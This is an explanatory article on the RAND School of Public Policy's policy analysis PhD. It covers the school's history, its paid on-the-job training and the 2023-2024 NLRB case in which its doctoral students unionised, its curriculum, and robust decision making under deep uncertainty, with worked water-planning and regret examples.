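# On-the-Job Training and the Policy Analysis PhD at the RAND School of Public Policy (formerly Pardee RAND Graduate School)

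## Why a research institute runs a doctoral school

The RAND School of Public Policy is a graduate school inside RAND, a nonprofit research institute headquartered in Santa Monica, California. It opened in 1970 and has had four names, including the Pardee RAND Graduate School from 2004 to 2025. Its oldest degree is a PhD in policy analysis. Doctoral students take courses while working on studies that government agencies, foundations and other outside organizations have commissioned from RAND. The school calls this work on-the-job training (OJT) and requires it for the degree. Students also earn their funding, which the school calls fellowships, through this work.

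In the United States, students who want a doctorate in policy analysis normally go to a university, but RAND's students join an organization whose business is answering clients' questions. Much that is unusual about the degree comes from this difference.

### RAND and its sponsors

RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, a research project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company backed by the US Army Air Forces. Its task was to connect military planning with research and development decisions, hence the name. In May 1948 it left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit. Its only client then was the Air Force. By the 1960s, according to RAND's own account, its researchers were also studying domestic social and economic problems. More than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors now fund its work, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. RAND also operates four federally funded research and development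 centers, which are independent bodies that do research for the US government on national and homeland security.

A project's sponsor, meaning whoever pays for it, usually proposes the research question. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics, but maintains that its findings are based on evidence alone.

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 describe how its research contracts work. Each contract commits RAND to a particular piece of work, a timetable and a date for the final report, and RAND accounts for the completed study as the single thing the customer has bought. It records the revenue as it spends money on the work. Under nearly all its US government contracts, it also recovers overheads at rates it negotiates with the Defense Contract Management Agency. Personnel cost $323.5 million of the $431.6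 million that RAND spent on research that year. A student who joins a project therefore works on a study that a customer has already ordered, with a budget and a due date.

Contracts and grants brought in $426.2 million of RAND's $555.7 million total revenue. Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of the American portion, up from 89 percent the year before. Gifts added $96.7 million, and RAND uses such money partly to study questions that are too large or too new for a client to take on. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who put part of it toward the school and part toward a technology policy training program, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

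### What policy analysis means

Policy analysis compares options for a specific public decision against stated objectives, using evidence and models. One example is deciding how much of a medical bill an insured patient should pay. People may use care that does them little good if it is free, but a high charge may lead some to go without care they need. In the early 1970s, economists at RAND began designing the RAND Health Insurance Experiment to find out how different cost-sharing arrangements change people's use of health services, the quality of their care and their health. The experiment's conclusions encouraged private insurers to restructure their plans, according to *Charles Wolf Jr. Dies at 92* (2016), RAND's obituary of the economist whose department had hired the designers.

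Charles Wolf Jr., who was also the school's founding dean, put considerable effort into defining the new field. In *Policy Analysis and Public Management*, an address as president of the field's professional association, Wolf (1981) defined it as the application of scientific methods to problems of public policy, choice and implementation. He thought policy analysts take on broader questions than economists or operations researchers do, and use more statistics and mathematics than political scientists. In his view, they also care more than systems analysts about how officials will carry out a policy, and more than economists about equity and ethics. They often need to understand technology as well, for example to compare ways of basing the MX missile. Finally, he distinguished the field by its close association with experiments on public programs, such as the health insurance study.

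Wolf thought the combination of these traits was peculiar to the field, though he did not claim that any one of them was. This combination makes the field hard to teach. He said that excellence takes a balance of aptitude, formal training and experience. A university can readily supply the formal training, but it is harder to give students on a campus experience of advising on a live decision, with the agency's own data and a deadline.

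### The five-year experiment

RAND launched the school in 1970 as an experiment planned to last five years. Wolf had a Harvard doctorate in economics, had taught at Cornell and Berkeley, and had worked at RAND since 1955. He was already head of its Economics Department when he became dean, and he headed the department until 1981, so for the school's first decade he led both a large group of researchers and the students learning from them.

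The school was one of eight graduate programs in public policy that date from this period. According to RAND (2010), it was the only one to specialize in the doctorate and the only one at a policy research organization. Universities were mostly building master's programs. Duke University's history of its public policy school describes a heavily quantitative Master of Science at Carnegie-Mellon, a Master of Public Policy at Harvard, and disagreement across the country over curricula and even the names of the degrees. Duke started its own master's program in 1974.

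RAND's school awarded its first doctorate that same year. Its regional accreditor, the WASC Senior College and University Commission (WSCUC), had accepted it as a candidate in 1972 and accredited it in 1975, according to WSCUC's *RAND School of Public Policy*. By the end of the experiment's term, the school had a graduate and a recognized degree, and RAND kept it going. Wolf remained dean for nearly thirty years.

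The school was first called the RAND Graduate Institute and became the RAND Graduate School in 1987. The Pardee name followed a $10 million gift from Frederick S. Pardee, an economic analyst at RAND from 1957 to 1971 who later made a fortune in real estate. The gift more than tripled the school's endowment, which RAND (2003) had put at $4.3 million before the gift. By September 2025, RAND held $38.4 million in perpetuity for the school. The school became the RAND School of Public Policy in 2025.

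### Wolf's case for joining research and training

Wolf argued for this arrangement in March 1975, at a symposium in Cologne on planning in the West German public sector. *Research and Training in Policy Analysis* (Wolf, 1975) draws on the experience of RAND and its school. It describes what good policy research involves, from a precise statement of objectives to an explicit criterion for comparing the alternatives, and then the conditions people need to do it.

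Analysts need both organizational independence and what Wolf called "close-in access to information," a combination he described as a paradoxical blend. The people who hold the information about a program are generally the ones who run it, so an analyst who keeps a distance from them will miss things. But working beside them every day may lead an analyst to share their goals. Wolf thought that combining independence with access required "formidable management skills."

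RAND's claim to manage it rested on the position of independent research institutes. In *Interdisciplinary Policy Research in Independent Research Centers*, Walter Baer (1975) wrote that sponsors had set up such centers to get more independence than a government agency could offer, more interdisciplinary and policy-oriented work than a university, and fewer conflicts of interest than an industrial laboratory. Baer, like Wolf, was writing about RAND as an insider. Still, his comparison identifies what a doctoral student might find there and not in a university department: regular contact with a decision-maker's problem from outside the decision-maker's staff.

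Wolf's other argument was that research is interdisciplinary only if each specialist absorbs enough of the others' concepts and vocabulary for the results to be a real synthesis. Putting an engineer, an economist and a political scientist on one project is not enough. Wolf also complained that most policy analyses left out implementation, even though political difficulties may rule out the alternative that looks best on paper.

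Wolf extended this argument to a doctoral school, saying that combining research with training, as RAND was doing, "has great potential advantages." The reasoning seems to be that these are habits more than bodies of knowledge. A student can read that analysts should be both close and independent, but learns how hard that is only when a sponsor dislikes a draft. Students are also still forming a professional vocabulary, and may learn those of three disciplines at once more easily than a senior economist will learn a second.

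The argument is plausible, but it could hardly have been more than that in 1975. The dean of the program was making it only one year after the first student had graduated, so "potential" was the right word. One of its premises also needs scrutiny. If independence is half of what students are supposed to learn, it matters that sponsors choose most of the questions and federal agencies provide most of the money. RAND can reply that federal agencies have different interests and that a sponsor can choose a question without determining the answer. Both replies have some force, but neither addresses the questions that no sponsor wants to pay for. Gifts can fund that work, but they bring in less money than sponsors do.

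By 1981 Wolf had become more guarded about what better training could do for government. In his presidential address, he asked why public policy had fallen into disarray over the previous decade even though the training and practice of policy analysis had improved impressively. He argued that government suffers from growing too large. Its outputs, such as national security or good schooling, are hard to measure, and a single agency usually supplies each of them without competition, so leaders cannot safely delegate. They also cannot run everything from the top, because their time and judgment are limited. As government expands, its performance improves for a while, then peaks and declines. Wolf said good analysis might shift that curve, but he doubted it could change the curve's shape.

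He offered no measurements to support this proposition, and it is convenient for a dean because it excuses the analysts. But if it is even partly right, the general condition of American policy is a poor test of the school, and the training has to be judged by what the students do and what becomes of them.

### Could another institute do the same?

In June 2002, when nine students graduated, the news agency UPI asked Robert Klitgaard, the school's second dean, whether the school might be a prototype for other doctoral programs in public policy. Klitgaard doubted it. "Maybe it's an accident that it happened as it did," he said, adding that a new school of this kind would be very expensive and that there was by then too much competition.

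Two people at other think tanks agreed with him. Colin Johnson, who handled media relations at the Brookings Institution in Washington, also pointed to competition, and thought Brookings was one of the few institutes with the size, standing and money to try. Brookings had opened an accredited graduate school in 1924, long before RAND existed. The school offered a degree in public service and closed some time in the 1930s. It is the only American precedent that UPI found, and Johnson did not know why it closed.

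Tom G. Palmer, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, stressed RAND's head start. RAND already had a reputation for rigor and close connections with the Department of Defense when it opened the school, and Palmer saw "a really serious barrier to entry" for anyone coming later. The defense connection mattered for teaching as well as for money, because it put the school close to research on military and international questions. Wolf had complained in 1981 that academic policy programs avoided these questions as part of the legacy of Vietnam, even though many of the programs' methods came from defense analysis.

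Palmer had worked with RAND scholars in the 1970s on whether the United States should move to an all-volunteer force, and Klitgaard was describing his own school, but nobody in UPI's account thought the model would be easy to reproduce. Scale is another obstacle, which none of them mentioned. RAND's teams were working on more than 500 projects at any one time, and the school was admitting about 20 students a year to a program of about five years, which makes roughly 100 students and five projects for each. An institute with 30 projects could not offer that many students much choice of work, and in a bad year it might not have enough work for them. The school still describes itself, in a British Council listing, as the only graduate school within a renowned independent policy research organization.

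Klitgaard saw two advantages in copying the program. In his view, RAND researchers had more time for their colleagues than Harvard professors did, and applied research protected the program from the common criticism that American PhDs were irrelevant. Palmer gave more ambiguous praise, likening the degree to the certificates that software firms such as Microsoft award to show that the holder is truly competent at something. Most people expect a doctorate to show original scholarship as well.

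### Degrees, campuses and size

The school now teaches in Santa Monica, its main campus, and in Arlington, Virginia, just outside Washington. WSCUC's *RAND School of Public Policy, DC Campus* lists the same degrees for Arlington as for Santa Monica. These degrees are the PhD and the Master of Philosophy (M.Phil.) in policy analysis, a Master of National Security Policy that began in 2024, and a Master of Technology Policy that began in 2025. RAND calls the PhD program the oldest and largest in public policy in the United States.

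The school's size is hard to determine. It had 110 students in 2010, according to RAND's *Objective Analysis, Leadership Needed in Today's World, Adm. Mike Mullen Says* (2010). The accreditor now lists the equivalent of 203 full-time graduate students, while Data USA's statistics page *Pardee RAND Graduate School* lists 230 students for 2024, 37 percent of them full-time. If both figures described the same student body, part-time students would average about four-fifths of a full load, so the figures probably come from different years or counting methods. Both include master's students, so the growth since 2010 does not show that the doctoral program has grown.

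The PhD requires on-the-job training (OJT). Doctoral students can earn an M.Phil. after two years of coursework and part of the doctoral requirements, and they do project work during those years. The master's degrees in national security and technology policy are separate programs, which the school presents as preparation for careers in those fields rather than as an apprenticeship in RAND's research.

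## How project work is found, recorded and paid for

Doctoral students at the school have to find their own project work. RAND has an internal labor market, in which students look for studies to join and the researchers who lead those studies look for staff. Students log the hours they work, and RAND pays them by the hour.

Much of the public evidence about these arrangements comes from a dispute over whether the students are employees. In December 2022 a union petitioned the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections in private workplaces, to let the students vote on representation. To decide the case, the agency had to examine how the students get their work and how RAND pays them.

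### Finding a project

In *Ph.D. Graduate Student in Policy Analysis*, an advertisement from the 2024 admissions round, Pardee RAND Graduate School promised a fellowship earned on "RAND projects of the student's choice." A student with an economics degree who wants to work on health care therefore has to approach the leaders of health studies and get one to agree. Leaders have reason to be choosy, because each has a budget and a deadline to meet.

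A new student who can already clean a large dataset can contribute immediately. Students interested in a subject that no sponsor is currently paying for may have to start on another topic. Having to find project work is probably useful practice for a career in contract research, where people continue to find work in much the same way. It also exposes students to a risk that a guaranteed university stipend would spare them.

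RAND classifies the students who do this work as assistant policy researchers. They join its teams "initially as apprentices," according to Wikipedia's *RAND School of Public Policy*, and work more independently as they gain experience. An apprentice on a health study might review earlier research and prepare tables, and two years later might design part of the analysis. Students choose their projects, but the project leader decides what work is needed.

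### Recording the hours

Once on a team, the student logs hours in RAND's internal timekeeping system and enters a code for each hour. RAND's research staff follow a similar process, according to *NLRB Reaffirms that Graduate Students Are Statutory Employees under NLRA*, a summary of the National Labor Relations Board's ruling by Thelen, Stanevich and Harriger. All three are lawyers at Littler, a firm that represents employers. Their summary also describes the students' pay rules.

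Such codes let a research contractor charge each hour to the right study. If a student spends Monday on a hospital study for a federal agency and Tuesday on a schools study for a foundation, RAND charges each day's cost to the project the student worked on. RAND pays the student, mostly with money from sponsors. Classroom hours have no sponsor, and the fellowship does not pay for them.

### Fellowships and tuition

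In its student handbook, RAND stated that its fellowship "comes with a work requirement" and is "not a grant." At most universities, a fellowship is money that a student receives for studying. The school's advertisement for the 2024 round listed doctoral students' earnings as "upward of $30,000 in their first year and beyond," plus health insurance and paid parental leave.

Tuition is a separate charge. In *Apply to Pardee RAND* (2019), the Pardee RAND Graduate School offered new doctoral students a full-tuition scholarship for the first year, a partial one for the second and reduced tuition after that. In its advertisement for the 2024 round, the school promised only that scholarships and fellowships together would cover tuition and leave some money for living expenses.

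Under the 2019 terms, first-year students could spend their whole fellowship on living expenses. From the second year they also had to pay some tuition, and the fellowship was the obvious source for students without savings or outside money. Students therefore came to depend more on project hours in the later years, when they also had a dissertation to write. The school offered competitive dissertation funding, which could relieve some of this pressure.

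In a 2010 discussion on The GradCafe, an admissions forum, an anonymous contributor put the fellowship at $48,000 before tax, perhaps rising to $50,000, but said that students had to pay tuition and fees out of it, unlike in many graduate packages. So the lower figure given later, "upward of $30,000", does not show that students became worse off. It is a minimum, and the scholarships may have changed in between.

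The amount of work required also varies by degree. ResearchTweet's *MPhil in Policy Analysis at Pardee RAND Graduate School*, an undated repost of the school's publicity, puts the requirement at 150 days of OJT for a standalone professional version of the M.Phil. Spread over two years, that is about a day and a half a week. Those master's students could get scholarships of up to $25,000 and earn more than $30,000 from the fellowship, which the school presented as a way to offset much of their tuition. Doctoral students had a better offer, which covered their tuition and left them money to live on.

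### Working too few days, or too many

RAND pays students for the exact hours they work. According to Thelen and colleagues, students who work fewer hours than required owe RAND money, and those who work more keep the extra pay. Such a debt can arise if RAND pays the fellowship in regular installments and later compares the total with timekeeping records.

The following example is illustrative, and none of its figures are RAND's actual rates. Suppose a third-year student must work 100 days for a fellowship of $30,000, or $300 a day. RAND advances the $30,000 over the year. The student also owes $10,000 in tuition after the school's reduction. Ignoring tax, the year could end in any of these ways:

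| Days worked | Fellowship earned | Settlement with RAND | Left after tuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $24,000 | Student repays $6,000 | $14,000 |
| 100 | $30,000 | Nothing due | $20,000 |
| 110 | $33,000 | Student receives $3,000 more | $23,000 |

The student who misses 20 days has worked 20 percent less than required but has 30 percent less to live on, because tuition stays the same. This may happen through no fault of the student, for example if a sponsor delays a study or a project leader runs out of money in the spring. The student still bears the cost unless RAND waives the debt or lets the student make up the days.

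Financially, this fellowship is an hourly wage with a minimum number of hours. The school could reasonably reply that the minimum exists for training, and that a student who skips 20 days has missed part of the degree. These descriptions can both be true, and the labor case depended on whether the training purpose meant that the fellowship was not a wage.

### The union vote

The union, PRGS Organizes-UAW, is part of the United Auto Workers, which represents many graduate students as well as car workers. On June 15, 2023, the Board's regional director in Los Angeles ruled on the union's petition, finding that the students were employees and ordering an election. Brill (2023) reported the decision the next day in *Rand Grad School Students Can Unionize, NLRB Official Says*. RAND asked the Board in Washington to review the decision, but the vote went ahead while that request was pending.

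The NLRB docket, *The RAND Corporation*, lists 122 eligible voters. They were the full-time and regular part-time assistant policy researchers, including active-duty military officers but not military fellows on one-year assignments. The count on July 26, 2023, was 51 votes for the union and 26 against. Officials did not count two void ballots or nine challenged ballots, which were too few to change the result. The NLRB certified the union on August 2.

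The union received 51 of the 77 votes counted, or 66 percent, but that was only about 42 percent of everyone eligible. At least 34 eligible students did not vote. UAW Region 6's *Graduate Student Researchers at the RAND Corp. Vote to Unionize* mistakenly announced that 66 percent of all the researchers in the unit had voted in favor. It also gave the size of the unit as 121, while the docket has 122. A union needs a majority only of the valid votes, so the victory was clear, but the vote does not show that most of the students wanted a union.

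The union's supporters also said little publicly about what they wanted changed. Tara Blagg, a fourth-year student, spoke of better working conditions and a more equitable environment. Alejandra Lopez, in her second year, wanted a workplace "conducive to the highest quality research." Neither mentioned the day requirement or the repayment rule. RAND contested its students' petition, though the UAW pointed out that two other think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Urban Institute, had voluntarily recognized their researchers' unions in 2021.

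### RAND's case and the Board's answer

Under the legal test from the Board's 2016 Columbia University decision, students are employees if they work at their institution's direction and receive compensation for the work. RAND argued that its students did not meet this test because it gained no significant material benefit from their work and did not necessarily direct it.

On August 9, 2024, more than a year after the vote, the Board refused to review the regional director's decision. In its summary, the NLRB (2024) said that the students were employees because they received compensation for work on RAND's research projects, and that neither academic credit nor an educational purpose changed this. The Board also found that the students' work advanced a key part of RAND's business, but added that work does not have to be valuable to the employer to count as employment.

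RAND sells research, so its argument about benefit was hard to sustain. Training a beginner may well take more of a project leader's time than it saves, so RAND might gain little from a first-year student. But the same is true of many new employees, and their employers still have to treat them as employees. RAND's argument about direction was stronger, because students really can choose their projects. Still, choosing a study does not determine who directs the work on it, and RAND weakened this argument when it told the Board, while making another point, that principal investigators assign students to the work.

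As a fallback, RAND argued that if the students were employees, they belonged in one bargaining unit with its research staff. Under the Board's rules, an employer that wants to enlarge the unit a union has chosen must show that the two groups share an "overwhelming community of interest." RAND had some grounds for this claim, since the school tells applicants that they will work "side-by-side with RAND experts" on the same teams. Whether or not RAND intended this, a combined unit would also have required the union to win over many people who had not asked for it.

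The Board accepted that the two groups had some comparable skills and did some overlapping work. But the students belonged to a separate section of RAND and had different supervision, hourly pay, eligibility for benefits and length of working year. The Board added that some overlap did not rule out a separate unit, especially where one group's work was less skilled. RAND objected that the Board could not consistently call the students employees and then separate them from the employees they worked alongside. The Board saw no contradiction, and there does not seem to be one, since nurses and porters can all be employees of the same hospital without having to bargain together.

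RAND could have objected that a union bargaining over the number of OJT days would also be bargaining over part of the curriculum, because the days are a condition of both employment and the degree. That objection would have been harder to answer. Work and study requirements are much harder to separate at RAND than at a university, where teaching assistants can negotiate their hours without affecting what they must learn. This suggests that a contract would be more awkward to write, but it does not show that the students are not employees.

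### Why MIT's fellows were different

Three weeks before the RAND ruling, the Board had decided against a union at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The union wanted to represent about 1,000 graduate fellows, according to the NLRB's docket for the case, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*. RAND called the facts "strikingly similar" to its own. It argued that at both institutions, government money paid for research, principal investigators assigned students to it, and students could choose their field and the people they worked with.

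The Board thought RAND's students resembled MIT's fellows only in their pay. MIT's fellows pursued their educational goals "at their own discretion," as long as they made academic progress. RAND's students received money only if they worked, and the timekeeping system showed how much they had worked. An MIT fellow who spent a month reading instead of helping on a professor's project could still be making progress toward the degree, while a RAND student who did the same would have no paid hours that month.

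MIT also had students whose position was closer to that of RAND's students. The NLRB's *RD Decision and Order* (2023) explains that MIT's research and teaching assistants were already in a union, as were any fellows who also held one of those jobs. The litigation concerned only the fellows who held neither. RAND had compared its students with these fellows, whose funding did not depend on a job, even though its own students' funding did, according to its handbook.

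On the same day as the RAND decision, the Board also refused to review a ruling against a union at Brown University. The case involved 34 Master of Fine Arts students in acting and directing, who appeared in productions, directed them and worked as ushers as part of their course. According to Labor Relations Update's *The Show Can't Go On* (2024), the regional director found that the students were not employees because the productions were neither a key business operation nor a significant source of revenue for Brown, and because the students did not receive their funding in exchange for taking part.

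The Board relied on the second reason. It described the students' money as "funding to help [them] make academic progress and obtain their degrees," and did not use the point about revenue in its summary. This was consistent with its ruling on RAND the same day that students' work need not serve a key business operation. Together, the two rulings made payment for work decisive. Even if Brown's theater had been highly profitable, its students would have needed to show that Brown was paying them to perform.

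The same three members decided both cases, and the summary records no dissent in either. One of them, Marvin Kaplan, dissented from all three other representation decisions that the summary lists for that day. The RAND ruling therefore does not appear to have been a close decision under the law at the time. However, it was an unpublished order that applied the Columbia decision, and it remains only as secure as that decision.

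### Bargaining since the ruling

After certification, RAND had to bargain with the union, but the two sides did not have to reach an agreement. On October 28, 2024, the union filed a charge accusing RAND of bargaining in bad faith and of changing terms without negotiating. The NLRB's docket, *The Rand Corporation, Pardee Rand Graduate School*, does not identify the changes. The NLRB approved the withdrawal of the charge on January 21, 2025. Unions withdraw charges when they settle a dispute or when they expect to lose, so the withdrawal does not show which side conceded.

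As of December 2026, there is no public sign of a first contract at RAND. A UAW newsletter on the year's higher education campaigns (2025) does not mention one, though the union cautioned that its list was incomplete. It is unclear whether bargaining has changed students' pay, their required days or the rule that they must repay a shortfall.

The legal background has also become less favorable to the union. In March 2026 the National Institutes of Health announced that it intended to stop recognizing its union of about 5,000 early-career researchers, on the grounds that they are not employees. The law firm McGuireWoods thought this might foreshadow a change in how the Board treats graduate students at private universities. That is uncertain, because the institutes are a federal agency and the Board's rules cover private employers. But private universities are raising the question too. When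 Harvard's graduate student union authorized a strike in October 2026, the university warned that labor law might not protect the strike, and the union disputed this, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Graduate Student Union Authorizes Another Strike* (2026).

The Board has reversed itself on this before. From 2004 until the Columbia decision in 2016, it held that graduate assistants were not employees because their relationship with the university was primarily educational. If it returned to that view, the academic credit and training purpose, which did not help RAND in 2024, would count for much more. The union could still cite the coded hours and the repayment rule, but it would have to show that they outweighed the credit and training.

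## What the courses teach, and how students learn to decide under deep uncertainty

The doctorate combines project work with required courses, electives, a comprehensive examination and a dissertation. The courses have to make students with very different first degrees useful on a research team fairly quickly, because their fellowships depend on it.

### The required subjects

In an undated description of the program, Pardee RAND listed required courses in policy analysis, economics, quantitative and qualitative methods, the social and behavioral sciences, ethics, and technology and society. Students could also choose from 75 electives, which changed over time. That is a lot for a school with about 200 students, and RAND can probably offer so many only because its researchers are also the faculty.

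The school requires so many subjects because a single project can draw on several of them. Suppose a student joins a study of how much insured patients should pay toward their medical bills, the question behind the RAND Health Insurance Experiment. Economics courses teach the student to expect people to use less care as its price rises, and to ask whether the money saved is worth the treatment lost. Measuring the drop takes quantitative methods, because people who expect to be ill tend to buy generous insurance, and a simple comparison of plans would confuse the effect of low charges with the effect of poor health.

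Records can show that patients stopped filling prescriptions but seldom show why, so the team may need to conduct interviews. Courses in qualitative analysis prepare students to choose whom to interview and to compare the answers systematically. The social and behavioral sciences help the team interpret those answers. Some patients may have misread their plan, for example, or put off a cheap appointment and needed an expensive one later. Ethics matters when the team decides whether to report only the average effect or to show the effect on poor patients separately. Technology and society is the least obvious fit, but it is relevant because video appointments change both the cost of a visit and who can attend one.

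A student can be weak in some of these subjects and still do well on projects. Teams divide their labor, so a good interviewer might go two years without running a regression. The school requires a comprehensive examination and a thesis for the doctorate, according to Peterson's *Program in Policy Analysis*, a directory entry for applicants. The examination should discourage students from neglecting their weak subjects, since they have to take it without their teammates.

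### Policy analysis as a skill

In 1975, Wolf gave policy analysis more definite content by describing good policy research as, in effect, a set of tasks a teacher could assign and grade. Without such a description, policy analysis can sound like a name for whatever the other subjects leave out.

An analyst starts from a concrete decision about a policy or program and builds a model of the interactions that matter to it. The analyst then states precise objectives, designs alternatives and compares their performance by an explicit criterion that follows from the objectives. In the insurance study, "cut spending per member by 10 percent without leaving more people with untreated high blood pressure" would be precise enough for two analysts to agree on whether a plan had met it, while "control costs" would be too vague.

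Designing alternatives is probably the step students from academic departments have practiced least. An economist can publish a good estimate of how charges affect visits to the doctor, but a policy analyst also has to invent plans, such as a percentage charge with an annual limit or free care for chronic illnesses, and work out how each would perform.

Wolf also wanted analysts to test their plans for side effects and against all uncertainties, including possible countermeasures. "Countermeasures" is a military planning term for an opponent's reactions to something like a new weapon, but people and organizations also react to civilian policies. If patients have to pay for each visit, for example, a clinic might split one long appointment into two.

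Sometimes nobody can say how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. Wolf's answer was a scoring matrix, a table that shows how each plan does on each objective separately. To calculate a single total instead, the analyst would have to decide how many dollars a stroke is worth. The total would look more decisive, but an official who saw only that number might never notice that the analyst had made this choice.

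### The 2019 redesign

In January 2019, the school based a redesign on Wolf's old complaint that implementation was neglected. RAND (2019) described the policy programs of the early 1970s, including its own, as traditional academic programs that drew on economic theory and looked to the federal government to solve problems, and it thought most of them still were. The school planned to shift its focus from devising solutions to carrying them out. This was a little unfair to Wolf, but it suggests that implementation was still neglected even though the problem had been recognized in 1975.

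Planning had begun nearly five years earlier, with the question of what a policy school would look like if RAND built one from scratch to open in 2030. The resulting design had three "streams." Pardee RAND Graduate School had renamed all three by October 2019, when it was asking applicants for fall 2020 to choose one.

| Name in January 2019 | Name by October 2019 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Research and Analysis | Research, Analysis, and Design | Continue the school's rigorous analysis, but take on more complex social problems and design policies for them |
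| Technologist | Technology Applications and Implications | Bring in computer scientists and engineers to develop new tools in a physical laboratory |
| Policy in Action | Community-Partnered Policy and Action | Send students, faculty and researchers to work inside a few communities for months or years |

Every student would also take part in design studios, an idea the school borrowed from architecture. Small teams would work in parallel on one large problem, such as homelessness, then present their ideas, criticize each other's and try again. This could give students practice in abandoning a first idea. Commissioned research seldom allows that, because a sponsor usually pays one team for one report by a fixed date.

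It is unclear how long the streams lasted, or whether doctoral students still choose one. The school's more recent British Council listing has four degrees. One of them, the Master of Technology Policy, covers similar ground to the technology stream, but none is in community work. The community stream was the most ambitious part of the redesign because the school hoped to stay with each place for ten years or more. That commitment also made it the hardest part for RAND to fund, since it would need a long-term donor or a long series of sponsors.

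### AI in the classroom

In an interview that RAND (2026) published in June, Nancy Staudt, the current dean, said that some faculty members use AI in their classes and that the school encourages students to use it as they learn and think through ideas. She also wants students to graduate with the skills they need and not to rely on AI for everything. She called this a "dual approach," in which students learn both to use AI well and to understand its limits, under clear guidelines. She did not say what the guidelines allow in an examination or a dissertation.

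The choice of which AI uses to allow matters more at RAND than at most universities, because AI can now do much of the work that project leaders give to beginners, such as summarizing earlier research and writing the code for tables. A student who gives all of this work to a model may finish sooner but take longer to notice the model's mistakes. Working faster could also mean fewer paid hours on a study.

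### Planning without an agreed forecast

Wolf's advice to consider all uncertainties is easiest to follow when analysts know the odds. An insurer with records on a million drivers can estimate next year's accidents quite closely. A water agency has no comparable records for estimating the rainfall and population it will face in 25 years, and its engineers, customers and critics may not accept the same climate model. The agency faces deep uncertainty, which means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes.

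Analysts traditionally settle on a best forecast and then recommend the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that under deep uncertainty this approach encourages either gridlock or overconfidence. People may argue about the forecast and never get to the plans, or they may adopt a plan that fails because the forecast was wrong. The method they describe, robust decision making (RDM), instead starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

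Several developers of RDM have taught at the school. Robert Lempert, a physicist by training, is a professor of policy analysis there, according to Fulbright University Vietnam's *Robert J. Lempert*. He also directs a RAND center that Frederick Pardee, the school's former namesake, endowed with a $5 million pledge in 2001. The center is RAND's laboratory for new methods in this field, according to RAND's *Pardee Center for Longer Range Global Policy and the Future Human Condition*. David Groves, who works with natural resource managers, is also a professor at the school, according to King's College London's *Course overview*.

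Steven Popper, an economist, was the school's professor of science and technology policy when he chaired the field's 2018 conference, according to DMDU Society's *DMDU 2018 Annual Meeting Booklet* (2019). He now has a post in Mexico, though Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Steven Popper* still lists his RAND professorship. It is unclear which electives now cover RDM, or whether every doctoral student has to learn it. Students can also encounter the method on projects, and some have used it in their dissertations.

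### RDM step by step

One of RAND's early applications was for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. In 2005 the agency adopted a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent. The plan did not account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency reconsider it.

An RDM study begins by framing the decision. The people involved list their goals, the actions open to them and the uncertainties they cannot control, and analysts build a model that connects these. In this case the agency decided that the plan would fail if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, exceeded the original best estimate by at least 20 percent. This step involves more judgment than computing, since the same plan would have looked safer with a threshold of 40 percent.

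Next, the analysts test each plan in many futures, each a combination of assumptions such as a drier climate, expensive imported water and slow progress on recycling. RAND tested the 2005 plan in 200 futures, and it failed in about 120. Nobody knew how likely each combination was, so this does not mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing.

The third step, called scenario discovery, is to use statistical methods to find a short description of the conditions that the failures share. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination. Costs were high if precipitation fell by at least 10 percent, the share of it soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported supplies more severely than expected. Otherwise the plan did reasonably well. The agency's managers could discuss this description without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

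The analysts then compare the tradeoffs between plans. The agency could invest more at the start, or it could keep the same early investments, check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap grew too large. According to Lempert and colleagues, the checks alone cut failures from about 120 to 30. Adding every proposed early improvement to the original plan instead of the checks removed almost all failures but would have been harder to carry out. RAND had no good cost figures for the improvements, so it ranked the plans by difficulty.

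Finally, the participants revise the plan and can test the new version in the same way. The agency chose regular checks plus some early investment in recycling and storing water for dry years, which left 25 failures. Most of the gain therefore came from the checks, but it depends on the model's assumption that the agency always responds when the gap passes the threshold. A real agency may have to persuade its customers to pay.

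### Regret, with an example

Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is the value of the best available plan in a given future minus the value of the plan being judged. A plan that does badly in a drought has low regret if every other plan would do about as badly.

Suppose a water agency has three plans and considers two futures. Rainfall holds up in future 1 and declines in future 2. Plan A relies on rain, plan C invests heavily in recycling, and plan B does some of each. The values are invented and could represent millions of dollars of net benefit.

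| Plan | Value in future 1 | Value in future 2 | Regret in future 1 | Regret in future 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The best plan in future 1 is A, worth 100, so B's regret there is 100 − 70 = 30. The best plan in future 2 is C, worth 65, so B's regret there is 65 − 60 = 5. B's largest regret is smaller than that of any other plan, which makes B the most robust by this test, called minimax regret. But B is not the best plan in either future, so an agency that picked a forecast and then the best plan for it would never choose B.

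Expected value gives a different way to compare them. If future 1 has probability *p*, the plans are worth:

- A: 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 80*p*
- B: 70*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 10*p*
- C: 50*p* + 65(1 − *p*) = 65 − 15*p*

B beats C when *p* is above 0.2 and beats A when *p* is below 4/7, or about 0.57, so B has the highest expected value between those figures. An engineer who puts the probability at 0.3 and a council member who puts it at 0.5 can therefore both support B without agreeing on the forecast. Someone who is sure that it is at least 0.7 should still prefer A, and the calculation shows that they disagree with the other two about whether *p* is above 4/7.

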